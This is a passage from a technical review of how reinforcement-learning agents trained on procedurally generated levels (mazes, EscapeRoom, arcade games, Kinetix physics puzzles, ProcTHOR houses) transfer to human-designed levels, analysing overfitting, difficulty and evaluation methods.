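3. Select the $\alpha$% of levels on which it succeeded least often.
4. Let it play those levels again, and report its average success rate in the new attempts.

Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the *conditional value at risk*. The repeat in step 4 corrects for bad luck. If a student that succeeds 90% of the time on every level makes ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, it will do badly on some of them by chance. Its average on the 100 levels with the fewest successes would be about 58%, but when it plays those levels again, the average returns to 90%.

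Rutherford and colleagues used this test to compare existing teachers with their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL). It rests on a simple score. If the student solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the student succeeds and so has something to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. The score is zero for levels the student always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p=0.5$. In mazes, SFL regularly plays 25,000 random levels without training on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains half on these and half on new random levels. Because the simulator runs thousands of mazes in parallel, a full training run took 28.5 minutes, about the same as DR and less than PLR⊥.

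SFL responds to a weakness in the usual estimates of regret. In a simulated robot-navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that two common estimates rose with the student's success rate (correlations of 0.61 and 0.51), although true regret should fall as success rises. Teachers that use such estimates keep replaying levels the student has already mastered. On average, students solved the levels in ACCEL's store 97% of the time and those in PLR's 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the levels SFL selected. When the researchers instead used the failure rate on levels known to be solvable, which is close to true regret, the results were about as good as SFL's. The problem is therefore the estimates, not the idea of training on high-regret levels.

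Selecting levels by learnability can also leave out the ones that expose a shortcut. A student that relies on a shortcut may fail every time on the rare levels where it does not work. Those levels then have $p=0$ and a learnability of zero, the same score as an impossible level. SFL will not select them, although true regret would rank them at the top.

Rutherford and colleagues trained ten agents per method on mazes with up to 60 wall blocks. Most methods did about equally well on the human-designed mazes, but SFL did significantly better than all the others on the worst generated mazes. When the test mazes had at most 30 blocks, the methods again performed very similarly, which the researchers attributed to the link between the number of blocks in a maze and its difficulty.

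SFL's lead on the worst generated mazes has been taken as a sign that it trains more robust students. But this robustness brought the students little or no benefit on mazes made by people, so robustness within the generator's design space may be separate from the ability to transfer beyond it.

All 10,000 test levels come from the training generator, so the test cannot detect reliance on a pattern that holds in every level the generator produces. In the toy room described earlier, the coin lies at the top right in 98% of levels and at the bottom right in 2%. A student that always goes to the top right corner would score about 0 on its worst 2% of levels and 0.8 on its worst 10%, so the test reveals this habit. A student that always goes right and then matches the coin's height would score 1.00 at every $\alpha$, even though it would miss any coin on the left.

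The test can also miss levels that the generator rarely draws. A type of maze that turns up once in 100,000 draws has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. If one does appear, it is only one of the 100 mazes in the worst 1%.

The worst-case measure could also use a different generator from the one used in training. The program behind PerfectMaze draws branching mazes and can generate 10,000 of them as easily as the block generator can. A score on the worst 1% of those would answer the objection that a few hand-made mazes are arbitrary, and it would still test students on mazes that 25 or 50 blocks cannot build. Opening a few walls at random in each maze would add the islands that defeat a wall-follower.

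## Puzzle and arcade games: generated levels against levels drawn by people

The race-track and maze experiments tested students on at most twenty human-made levels. In *GriddlyJS*, Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022) drew a hundred in about eight hours. They used GriddlyJS, a program for designing grid games in a web browser, to build a puzzle game called EscapeRoom. They trained students on random levels of the game and compared how often the students solved generated levels and human-drawn ones.

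### EscapeRoom

The player in EscapeRoom has to reach a cherry tree. Water, lava, stone or diamonds may block the way, and the player uses tools to get past them. With wood and a work table, the player can make a wooden pickaxe, which picks up stone. Putting a stone on water or lava and picking it up again leaves a cell the player can walk on. Diamonds require an iron pickaxe, which takes several more steps to make. Reaching the tree earns 10 points and ends the attempt. Most other achievements, such as collecting wood or building a furnace, earn 1 point the first time.

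The level generator is a modified version of the one in Crafter, a survival game that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. It uses smooth random noise to divide the map into patches of grassland, lake and mountain. Within a patch, it scatters objects such as trees with the same probability at every location. The EscapeRoom version also adds one cherry tree. The player can walk to it in most levels, but it is occasionally on an island.

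Some of the human-drawn levels also need only walking, such as level 1, which is a maze. Others need a long chain of steps. In level 37, the player collects wood, makes a wooden pickaxe, picks up a stone and uses it to cross water to more wood. The player then goes back to make a stone pickaxe, fetches coal, returns again to make an iron pickaxe, and clears the diamond in front of the tree.

Bamford and colleagues trained ten students with PPO for 50 million steps each. An attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so every student played at least 100,000 random levels. At regular intervals, they tested the students on the 100 human-drawn levels and on 100 generated ones. Throughout training, the students solved the generated levels at a significantly higher rate than the human-drawn ones. Bamford and colleagues report the solve rates only as curves in a graph and conclude that the students perform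 "poorly" on the human-drawn levels.

### How unlikely a human-drawn level is

Bamford and colleagues call the human-drawn levels "exponentially unlikely" to fall inside the distribution of generated ones. They give no calculation, but a small example shows the idea. Suppose a designer walls in the cherry tree with diamonds, and the generator turns each nearby cell into a diamond with probability 1%, independently of the others. The player moves in four directions, so a wall around a square yard of $n\times n$ cells needs $4n$ diamonds. The generator produces that wall with probability

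$$0.01^{4n}=10^{-8n}$$

Even the smallest wall, with a diamond on each side of the tree, appears only once in 100 million levels, so a student that plays 100,000 levels has a one in a thousand chance of seeing it. For a yard of 3×3 cells, the probability is $10^{-24}$. The probability falls exponentially with the number of cells that have to be right.

Multiplying the cell probabilities works only if the cells are independent. Scattered objects are roughly independent, but terrain is not, because smooth noise makes cells next to water likely to be water too. A ring of water around the tree is therefore much more common than a ring of diamonds, which is consistent with the occasional islands in the generated levels.

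An exact layout can have a tiny probability even if the generator often draws similar levels. If each of 100 cells is grass or forest with equal probability, every layout has a probability of $2^{-100}$, including the one the generator has just drawn. The student's training depends on how often the generator draws levels of the same kind, such as those where the player has to make an iron pickaxe to reach the tree. The level with the walled-in tree may well belong to $\Theta$, but such levels are so rare that they are effectively absent from training.

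### Why the students might fail

The student in EscapeRoom could learn from the generated levels to collect whatever points are nearby and then walk to the tree. With a discount factor of 0.99, a student next to the tree gains from a detour for one more point only if the round trip takes at most nine steps. The points for achievements teach it something about tools, but it seldom has to use one to open a route. A student with this habit would solve most generated levels and fail in level 37. Walking is usually enough in the generator's levels but not on the islands, so this is a statistical regularity of the generator.

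The long chains would also be hard for a student without that habit. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a chain of ten steps 35% of the time. A single missed step may be enough to fail, and many of the human-drawn levels have more steps than a typical generated level. Bamford and colleagues also wanted these to be "new and challenging levels", and they recommend their program for designing levels that defeat the best current methods.

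A human player recorded a solution to each of the hundred levels, which rules out the trivial explanation that some levels are unsolvable. The paper does not state whether every solution fits within the 500 steps a student gets.

The timing of the gap could help tell overfitting from difficulty. A student that has hardly learned anything can't have overfitted yet, so a gap at the earliest checkpoints would suggest that the human-drawn levels are harder, perhaps because the tree is farther away. A later fall in performance on those levels would have pointed to overfitting, as on the race tracks, but Bamford and colleagues describe none.

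### Four arcade games in 2018

An older experiment has fewer human-made levels but more to compare them with. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote generators for four arcade games that each came with five human-designed levels. They studied those levels first, so the generated and human-designed levels should be more alike than in EscapeRoom. Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which controls the number of enemies and other objects, the complexity of the layout and, in two of the games, the size of the playable area.

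They trained agents from screen images with A2C, a learning algorithm older than PPO. One method kept the level difficulty at 1. The other started it at 0, then raised it by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by the same amount after each loss. Most results are averages over four agents. Each agent made 30 attempts at every human-designed level and 30 at generated levels of difficulty 1.

The games have different scoring rules, and some levels contain more points than others. A fairer comparison measures how far the student gets from the score of a player that acts at random to the highest possible score:

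$$\frac{S_{\text{student}}-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{max}}-S_{\text{random}}}$$

The table applies this formula to the published scores. For each game, it uses the training method that did better on generated levels of difficulty 1.

| Game | What the generator fixes | Generated levels | Human-designed levels, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Player starts in the middle; the pattern of gems repeats across the map | 66% | 66% (44–80%) |
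| Zelda | Key, door and enemies start far from the player | 65% | 28% (9–46%) |
| Boulderdash | Layout looks like a cave | 18% | 10% (4–16%) |
| Frogs | Player starts at the bottom, never in a river row; goal at the top | 57% | 0% |

Human design alone doesn't make a level harder for a student. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, the students do as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. This result comes from a single student, but three others that trained with changing difficulty show much the same pattern, with 46% on generated levels and 43% on human-designed ones.

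Zelda agents have to fetch a key and leave through a door without dying. They lose more than half of their score on the human-designed levels. The same network got at least 82% of the maximum on four of these levels when trained directly on them, so it can carry out the actions they require, although it may have memorised them. Even on generated levels, a good score does not mean that an agent has learned the task. Justesen and colleagues watched replays and saw agents kill enemies reliably but only sometimes take the key to the door. They could not tell whether the mazes were too tricky or the agents had not learned to go for the key.

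In Boulderdash, where students collect gems while avoiding boulders and enemies, whether performance drops on human-designed levels depends on the measure. The students score 4.6 points more than random play on generated levels and 4.9 points more on human-designed ones. Their score as a percentage of the available points falls because human-designed levels contain about 50 points on average, compared with 30 in generated ones. The students usually die early, so the extra points make little difference to their scores. This looks more like weak play on both kinds of level than overfitting to the generator.

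The most striking case is Frogs, in which the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. Students that win 57% of generated levels won none of their 600 attempts at the human-designed ones. These attempts are not independent, because they cover only five levels and four students. But even if the students either always win or always lose a given level, the probability that five random levels from the generator would all be losing ones is only $0.43^5$, or about 1.5%. The human-designed levels therefore probably differ from the generator's usual output in some way that affects the students' performance.

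Justesen and colleagues regard generated Frogs levels of difficulty 1 as about as hard as the human-designed ones, but they judged this from pictures of the levels. They also note that the fifth human-designed level has a river in the starting row, which their generator never produces. That may explain the failure on that level, but not on the other four. The goal's position probably isn't the cause, since it is at the top in both the generated and the human-designed levels. For the same reason, an agent could rely completely on the goal being at the top, and this test would not reveal it.

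### Maps of generated and human-designed levels

To see whether the human-designed levels lie inside the generators' distributions, Justesen and colleagues drew a map for each game.

1. They generated 1,000 levels of difficulty 1 and added the five human-designed ones.
2. They turned each level into a long list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every combination of position and tile type. An entry is 1 if that type of tile is at that position.
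3. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each list to two numbers, which are the level's coordinates on the map.
4. They ran a clustering program called DBSCAN on the map. It looks for places where at least ten levels lie within a distance of 0.5, joins neighbouring places of this kind into clusters, and labels the levels left over as outliers.

PCA finds the direction in which the lists differ most. If $x_i$ is the list for level $i$, $\bar x$ the average list and $m$ the number of levels, that direction is

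$$u_1=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(u\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\big)^2$$

The second direction, $u_2$, is the direction at right angles to $u_1$ along which the levels vary most. The coordinates of level $i$ are $u_1\cdot(x_i-\bar x)$ and $u_2\cdot(x_i-\bar x)$.

The cluster maps are poor predictors of the agents' scores. In Zelda, the human-designed levels fall in the same single cluster as the generated ones, yet the agents lose more than half of their score on them. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels are distant outliers, probably because they have a fixed amount of open space, but the agents score about as many points on them as on generated levels. Only Solarfox fits the expectation that agents do well on levels similar to the generated ones. Its human-designed levels fall into two of the three clusters, and the agents handle them well. In Frogs, four of the human-designed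 levels lie near one small cluster and the fifth is far from everything. The agents never win on any of the five. Justesen and colleagues write that the reason is not clear.

### What such a map can hide

PCA chooses its axes by how much the levels vary, and a fixed regularity does not vary at all among generated levels. Suppose the five human-designed levels all break such a regularity, and this moves them a distance $d$ away from the generated ones in a direction in which the generated ones never differ. With five such levels out of 1,005, the variance in that direction is

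$$\frac{5}{1005}\times\frac{1000}{1005}\times d^2\approx0.005\,d^2$$

The direction becomes one of the map's two axes only if this variance is larger than the variance along the axis it would replace, which requires $d$ to be about 14 times the standard deviation along that axis. Otherwise the map doesn't show the difference, and the human-designed levels can appear in the middle of the generated ones.

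Small changes that greatly affect play are especially easy to miss. Moving one object to an empty tile changes at most four entries in a level's list, while replacing a road with a river across a row of twenty tiles can change forty. This is why the Frogs map breaks up into 19 clusters, which mostly reflect the arrangement of roads and rivers. Moving the coin in a CoinRun level would barely change the level's position on a map, although the move is enough to make an agent run past the coin.

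Two levels can also lie far apart on the map and play the same. Withington and Tokarchuk (2022), in *Compressing and Comparing the Generative Spaces of Procedural Content Generators*, tested maps of this kind on three other games. For every pair of levels, they compared the distance on the map with the difference in simple properties, such as the number of empty tiles. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that pairs farther apart on the map always differ more in the property, and 0 would mean no such tendency. With PCA, the correlation for empty tiles was 0.66 in Lode Runner and 0.50 in Super Mario, but only 0.02 in Boxoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. The correlation for the number of enemies in Lode Runner was also about zero.

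The three sets of Boxoban levels differed mainly in how often trained agents had failed to solve them. The sets overlapped heavily even on the best Boxoban map, which used a method other than PCA, so even that map did not separate the levels by difficulty. The two levels farthest apart on it looked much alike to a person, with similar structures in different halves of the grid. Withington and Tokarchuk consider this a general weakness of the approach. If a wall moves one tile to the side, it occupies different entries in the list, even though the player can deal with it in the same way.

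*Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) applies PCA to a set of measured properties instead of the tiles. In a study of overfitting, those properties could include the length of the shortest solution and the number of tools it needs. The map would depend on which properties the researchers chose, and it would still miss any regularity they had not thought to measure.

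### Unfamiliar or harder

Neither experiment separates the effect of unfamiliar levels from the effect of hard ones. The EscapeRoom experiment has five times as many human-drawn levels as the four arcade games together, ten students, and the same rules and time limit for both sets of levels. But it does not control for difficulty, and Bamford and colleagues do not measure how much each human-drawn level differs from the generated ones. The gap they found could arise because the students overfit to easy terrain or because the human-drawn levels are harder.

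Justesen and colleagues provide better controls. Their difficulty setting makes the generated levels roughly comparable to the human-designed ones, and the scores from random play and the highest possible scores show how much an agent could improve on each level. Frogs and Zelda are the strongest evidence that an agent can do well on a generator's hardest levels and still fail on human-designed levels of seemingly similar difficulty. Solarfox is a counterexample. The outcomes most likely differ because each generator missed different features of the human-designed levels, but with only five of those levels per game, a few hard ones could also explain much of a drop in score.

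Without any new training, a researcher could use the recorded solutions to sort the hundred EscapeRoom levels by the number of actions and tools used, and compare them with generated levels that need about as many. If the students fail in the maze of level 1 but solve generated levels with equally long walks, the layout is the problem, since neither level needs a tool. If they solve the human-drawn levels that only need walking but fail on those that need an iron pickaxe, the researcher should also test them on matched generated levels that need one. Failure there too would mean the students hadn't learned the tool chain well enough to use it on either kind of level.

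## Physics puzzles: random levels against 74 hand-made ones

A generator with a much larger design space might give a student fewer regularities to rely on. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built such a generator for two-dimensional physics puzzles and tested its students on 74 hand-made levels. The same rules cover a car that has to jump a gap, a walking robot, a pinball table and a lunar lander.

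### The game and its generator

Every level contains one green shape and one blue shape. The student earns 1 point if these two shapes touch and loses 1 point if the green shape touches a red one. Either event ends the attempt. During training, the student also gets a small reward for bringing the green shape closer to the blue one.

A level consists of circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. A joint either fixes two shapes together or lets them turn around a shared point, and a motor can drive the turning. A thruster pushes the shape it is attached to. At each step, the student runs each motor forwards, backwards or not at all, and turns each thruster on or off. It receives the position, speed and other properties of every object, so it needs no memory.

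In outline, the generator works as follows:

1. It starts with a floor, a ceiling and two side walls, none of which can move.
2. It adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape, and tries to reject any that would overlap another shape at the start.
3. It makes sure that the level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster.
4. It plays the level with all motors and thrusters off. If this do-nothing policy solves the level, the generator throws the level away.

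Unsolvable levels stay in, because there is no practical way to recognise them all. Matthews and colleagues sort both the random and the hand-made levels into three sizes:

| Size | Polygons | Circles | Joints | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The polygon limits appear to include the floor, ceiling and walls, which would leave a small level with room for only three other shapes.

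### Regularities that remain

According to Matthews and colleagues, the hand-made levels lie within the support of the training distribution, so the Kinetix generator could in principle produce them. Jiang and colleagues' track generator, by contrast, cannot produce the Formula One circuits. If Matthews and colleagues are right, a feature common to all generated Kinetix levels cannot explain a failure on the hand-made ones, because they share it. Every level has the same four boundaries, scoring rule and limits on the number of objects, so a student can safely rely on these.

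The do-nothing filter could be an exception. It removes every level that a student can solve by waiting, so a student could learn that it always has to act. If any of the 74 hand-made levels can be solved by waiting, the generator can't produce it. Running the do-nothing policy on all 74 would show whether there are any. The filter probably makes little difference, since removing it had no large effect on the students' solve rate on medium hand-made levels.

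Statistical regularities are a more serious concern. Matthews and colleagues write that most random levels are either trivial or unsolvable. Working machines are probably rare too, like the walled-in trees in EscapeRoom, because many properties have to be right at once. If a usable car needs ten independent properties, such as wheel sizes and positions, each to fall within a particular fifth of its range, the probability is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Such a car would appear only a few times among the tens of millions of levels that Matthews and colleagues generated. A wider design space can therefore include the hand-made levels and still give the student almost no practice on levels like them.

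### Solve rates on the hand-made levels

Matthews and colleagues trained five students on random levels of each size. Each student trained for 5 billion steps, which takes about 35 hours on one graphics processor for small levels and 70 for large ones. They chose the training levels with SFL, which favours levels a student solves about half the time. At regular intervals, they tested the students on hand-made levels of the same size, which they did not use for training. They published the solve rates as curves and gave few numbers in the text.

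The students soon beat random play on the small hand-made levels and eventually solved most of them. They solved fewer of the medium levels. On the large ones, their solve rate rose very slowly and sometimes fell. Matthews and colleagues give two reasons for these poor results. The large levels are more complex in both training and testing, and the generator seems to produce more unsolvable levels as complexity increases, so the students get less useful practice.

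The students also improved steadily on fixed sets of 1,000 random levels of each size. But the difference between their solve rates on random and hand-made levels is hard to interpret, because the random sets may include unsolvable levels. If a share $u$ of the random levels is unsolvable and the student solves a share $p$ of the rest, its measured solve rate is

$$(1-u)\,p$$

For example, suppose half the levels in a random set are unsolvable. A student that solves 40% of the set solves 80% of the solvable levels. If it solves 60% of the hand-made levels, it seems to do better on those, but its success rate on solvable levels is 20 percentage points lower than in the random set.

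A steering test avoids part of this problem. Matthews and colleagues put a movable body in the middle of a level and a blue shape at the top, out of reach and at a random horizontal position, so the best a student can do is move the body directly underneath the shape. A student trained on medium levels did this very well with a hand-designed car and a hand-designed body with thrusters, and slightly less well with a snake. The 2,000 randomly generated bodies followed the target less closely. The test shows that the student's steering skill extends to bodies that people designed. It doesn't show that the student is better suited to human designs, since some random bodies may be almost impossible to steer.

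On a few levels, such as M-Thrust-Control, performance fell as training went on. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the decline may indicate "a bias in the levels trained on". The student may have learned a habit that usually works on random levels but fails on M-Thrust-Control, or it may have forgotten a skill that its training levels rarely required. Testing saved copies of the student from different points in training on random levels that also depend on careful use of thrusters could help distinguish these explanations. If the solve rate falls there too, the student has lost the skill in general.

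DR did worse than SFL at every level size, and on the large hand-made levels DR's students did worse than a policy that acts at random. PLR and ACCEL did not significantly outperform DR on medium or large levels. SFL uses the same random generator as DR, so part of DR's shortfall again comes from which levels it trains on.

Too many unsolvable levels could teach a DR student to be too cautious. Suppose that, among levels the student can't yet tell apart, moving around solves 5% but hits a red shape in 10%, while staying still does neither. Moving earns −0.05 on average and staying still earns 0, apart from the small reward for distance. A student that learns to stay still would fail hand-made levels that random movement sometimes solves. Matthews and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, DR students should run out of time more often than a random player does, and hit red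 shapes less often.

### Training on hand-made levels instead

Some of the hand-made levels may be hard for any student that has not practised them. *Vintix II* (2026) is a useful comparison because it trains on some of the hand-made Kinetix levels and holds out others for testing. It studies in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network adapts to a task from a record of play without changing its weights. The scores below are normalised so that random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

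| Held-out hand-made level | Return of random play | Normalised score of *Vintix II* |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Lunar Lander (large) | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Hard Pinball (large) | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| MuJoCo Walker (large) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Arm Hard (medium) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Thrustblock (medium) | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unicycle Balance (small) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expert gets a return of 1.0 on all six, so they are solvable. The network averages about 0.3 on them, although it scores 0.8 or more on nine of ten large levels from its training set. Training on human-designed levels therefore doesn't guarantee success on others. The network may have memorised its training levels, since at most a few dozen came from Kinetix. Even so, a low score on a held-out level such as Hard Lunar Lander is weak evidence of overfitting to a random generator.

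Random play also succeeds on some levels. If the returns count only the rewards of +1 and −1, a random player must solve Unicycle Balance in at least 40% of attempts to average 0.4. A student's solve rate on such a level is weak evidence of skill unless it is compared with the random player's rate.

### Failures of the learning algorithm

Two later studies suggest that the 2024 students also learned less from the random levels than they could have. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) examined why PPO stops improving. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of play and updates the policy several times on it. If the batch is small and the policy changes a lot between batches, the updates fit the noise in the sample, and the policy keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it.

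In an experiment with 512 randomly generated robot bodies in the physics engine that Kinetix uses, making each policy change smaller let students that had stopped improving resume learning at once. The network and the training levels had therefore not caused the plateau. In Kinetix itself, performance under standard settings stopped improving before 10 billion steps. With more than a million levels running in parallel, about 500 times as many as in 2024, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps.

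In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) report results on both random and hand-made levels. They changed the student's learning algorithm in two ways. First, they limited every network weight to a fixed range. Second, they had the student predict its return as probabilities over possible values instead of a single number, which makes learning less sensitive to large errors. They kept the same rules for choosing levels and the same number of training steps.

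With both changes, students got higher returns on generated levels and solved more of the hand-made ones. Students trained on medium and large levels benefited most. The changes also improved solve rates and returns with DR, PLR, SFL and ACCEL. Improvement on both kinds of level suggests that part of the original shortfall came from poor learning rather than overfitting to the generator. Because Obando-Ceron and colleagues measure return on the generated levels but solve rate on the hand-made ones, the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

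The generator's settings also affect how well the student does on the hand-made levels. In a single run, Matthews and colleagues trained a student on small random levels, then medium ones, then small ones again. Its solve rate on the medium hand-made levels rose during the second stage and fell during the third. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues repeated the sequence with PLR, their modified student kept more of the improvement than an unmodified one. The test levels never changed, so the rise and fall came from what the student was practising and how well it retained what it had learned.

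In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained students on ten successive sets of random Kinetix levels, each containing between 1 and 65,536 levels. With the largest sets, students got better at the first set while they trained on later ones, but their progress on new sets levelled off. All the sets came from the same generator, so the results cannot show whether the students relied on its regularities.

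### Fine-tuning on the hand-made levels

A student that fails a hand-made level at first may still have learned something useful for it. To test this, Matthews and colleagues took a student trained on medium random levels for 5 billion steps and *fine-tuned* it (continued its training) separately on each large hand-made level. For comparison, they trained a new student from scratch on each of those levels.

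Fine-tuning a pre-trained student generally worked better than training one from scratch. It made a large difference on Hopper-Hard and Walker-Hard, which are based on one- and two-legged robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The pre-trained student could not solve either level at first but learned to complete both competently, which students trained from scratch did not do consistently. On Thruster-Large-Obstacles, however, the pre-trained student learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

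In another experiment, students had to solve Car-Ramp, a level where a car must back away from its target to get enough speed to jump a gap. The reward discourages this, because the car loses points as it moves away. Students trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. A student pre-trained on large random levels solved the level about 5% of the time without any practice on it, and reliably after a little fine-tuning.

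The pre-trained student's initial successes probably explain the difference. A student that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and the learning algorithm can use each success to reinforce the actions that led to the reward. A student that never succeeds has only the misleading distance reward to learn from. Matthews and colleagues stress that this effect is rare and occurred on only 2 of the 74 levels. The Car-Ramp experiment also used only one pre-trained student, and another might not have had the same initial success.

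These results show that some of what the student learned on random levels also helps on hand-made ones. In Car-Ramp, the student already had some of the required behaviour before it saw the level. The evidence from Hopper-Hard and Walker-Hard is less direct, because the student failed both at first. It may have learned how motors move jointed bodies but not how to keep a particular leg balanced. Or its network may have become good at processing descriptions of shapes and joints, which would speed up learning even without any skill in movement.

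Fine-tuning can also hide overfitting, because practice on the new level can correct a bad habit. An agent that always drives straight at the target might need only a few successful jumps to stop. The zero-shot score measures how much the habit hurts performance, while the speed of fine-tuning depends on both the agent's useful skills and how easily it loses the habit. Matthews and colleagues don't explain the slow learning on Thruster-Large-Obstacles, which could come from such a habit or from a network that had become harder to train.

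The specialists could help separate unfamiliar levels from hard ones, because the number of steps a new student needs to learn a level from scratch roughly measures its difficulty. A researcher could train new students in the same way on a few hundred random levels, discard the levels that none of them learns, and pair each hand-made level with random ones that took about as long to learn. If the general student then does much worse on the hand-made level of each pair, difficulty for a new student cannot explain the drop, and unfamiliar layouts or habits learned from the generator become the more likely causes.

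## Generated houses against houses designed by people

In household navigation, the agent usually starts at a random place in an unfamiliar 3D home and receives the name of a kind of object, such as a bed. It has to find one with its camera and stop close to it. Generated homes differ from real ones both in appearance and in how their rooms and furniture are arranged. An agent that fails in real homes may therefore have learned the generator's layout rules, or it may not recognise a real sofa. The race tracks, mazes and puzzles don't have this complication.

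### How ProcTHOR builds a house

Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) built ProcTHOR, a program that generates furnished houses for navigation and similar tasks. It extends AI2-THOR, an indoor simulator with hand-made objects that an agent can move and open. ProcTHOR builds a house as follows:

1. It picks one of 16 hand-written room specifications. Each lists between one and ten rooms, their relative sizes and which of them should connect.
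2. It draws a rectangle for the outline. In a house with $n$ rooms, each side is normally a random whole number of metres within 1.5 of $3\sqrt n$. The program cuts up to ten rectangular pieces out of the corners, divides the rest into rooms, and enlarges the plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2.
3. It puts doors between rooms. Only a kitchen and a living room may share an opening without a door.
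4. It chooses wall colours, floor materials, a ceiling height and lighting.
5. It furnishes each room from above. It splits the free floor into rectangles, picks the largest one 80% of the time, and places a piece of furniture there, or a group such as a table with chairs. It then repeats this with the remaining floor, usually for seven rounds.
6. It hangs windows, paintings and televisions on the walls and puts small objects on the furniture. To decide how often a mug stands on a counter, for example, it uses counts from hand-made AI2-THOR rooms.
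7. It checks that an agent can get into every room without moving anything. If not, it starts again with the same specification.

Deitke and colleagues estimate that the specifications allow over 100 billion layouts, but all of these layouts share some features. Every house in the published set of 10,000 has a single storey and the same ceiling height throughout. The outer walls meet at right angles because the outline and the cuts are rectangular. A fridge always stands against a wall and never in a bathroom. House size varies, but the formula in step 2 gives an average of about 33 square metres of floor per room before the corner cuts, whether the house has two rooms or ten.

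Some of these regularities are useful because real homes share them. A student that looks for the fridge along the kitchen walls will usually be right in a real home too. Deitke and colleagues made the placement realistic on purpose, because searching would be much harder if a toilet could be anywhere in the house. But the generated houses have only one storey, so a student trained in them has never had to climb stairs, which some real homes require.

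### ArchitecTHOR and the number of houses

AI2-THOR already came with two sets of hand-made levels. AI2-iTHOR consists of single rooms, and RoboTHOR of small apartments with little visual variety. To test agents in larger and more realistic homes, Deitke and colleagues had professional 3D artists build ten houses, called ArchitecTHOR, which took about 320 hours. Five houses are for validation and five for testing, and none are used for training. Most of their objects come from ProcTHOR's library, but the artists made the countertops, showers and many of the cabinets specially.

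Deitke and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated houses to measure the effect of the number of training houses. They trained each agent until it succeeded in 80% of its training attempts, then tested it without further training on the three hand-made sets and on HM3D (Habitat-Matterport 3D), a collection of 3D scans of real buildings.

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D scans | AI2-iTHOR |
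|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 28.7% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 10.4% | 42.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 4.7% | 53.0% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 64.9% |

All four agents did equally well in training, so the differences within a column come from how well their skills carried over. With only ten houses, an agent can reach 80% by memorising them. The agents trained on more houses probably also needed more practice to reach 80%, so the number of houses may not be the only reason they improved.

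On RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, success rises with every tenfold increase in houses. On the HM3D scans, all of the improvement comes between 10 and 100 houses, and the agent trained on 10,000 houses does no better than the one trained on 100. Deitke and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more houses, but for the scans the table supports this only up to 100. The dips at 1,000 houses may be due to chance, since the results appear to come from one agent per row.

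One would expect that pattern if the generator lacks something that matters in the scans. As in CoinRun, training on more levels reduces memorising, but it can't add features the generator never produces, such as a second storey. AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR are closer to the generated houses because they share a simulator and many objects with them, and because ProcTHOR's rules for placing small objects come from those two sets.

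The columns also differ in difficulty. The average AI2-iTHOR room has 17 square metres of floor an agent can walk on, while the average HM3D home has more than 110. But the HM3D targets should be easier to spot, because they are limited to beds, chairs, sofas, plants, televisions and toilets, while the AI2-iTHOR and ArchitecTHOR targets also include mugs and apples.

ArchitecTHOR controls best for appearance, because the simulator and most of the objects are the same as in training. The agent trained on 10,000 houses succeeds in 27% of attempts there, 53 percentage points less than in training. Unfamiliar layouts may explain some of the drop, but the artists' houses are also larger than most generated ones and have better lighting. The largest generated houses are about as big, so testing the agent on those alone would show how much of the drop comes from size.

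Generated houses can still be better training material than hand-made ones. In their main experiment, Deitke and colleagues trained an agent on the 10,000 generated houses for 423 million steps. It succeeded in 31.4% of attempts on ArchitecTHOR, while an agent of the same design trained on the hand-made AI2-iTHOR rooms succeeded in 18.5%. On RoboTHOR it reached 55%, compared with 47% for an agent trained on RoboTHOR's own training apartments. A few dozen small hand-made levels evidently give an agent too little variety, even if each is well designed.

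### A hundred human-made homes against ten thousand generated ones

Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, compared ProcTHOR's houses with larger and more detailed homes made by people. HSSD-200 contains 211 houses, most of them real homes re-created in an interior-design program. Professional artists modelled the 18,656 different objects in them. Khanna and colleagues found that corridors and slanted walls were more common in these houses than in ProcTHOR's.

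The researchers converted the ProcTHOR houses to run in Habitat, the simulator they used for HSSD and the scans, and gave all agents the same network, sensors and six target objects. They ran training three times on each set of houses, each time until performance levelled off, and then tested the agents in homes they had not seen. Besides HM3D, the tests included MP3D (Matterport3D), an older set of scans that also covers some large public and commercial buildings.

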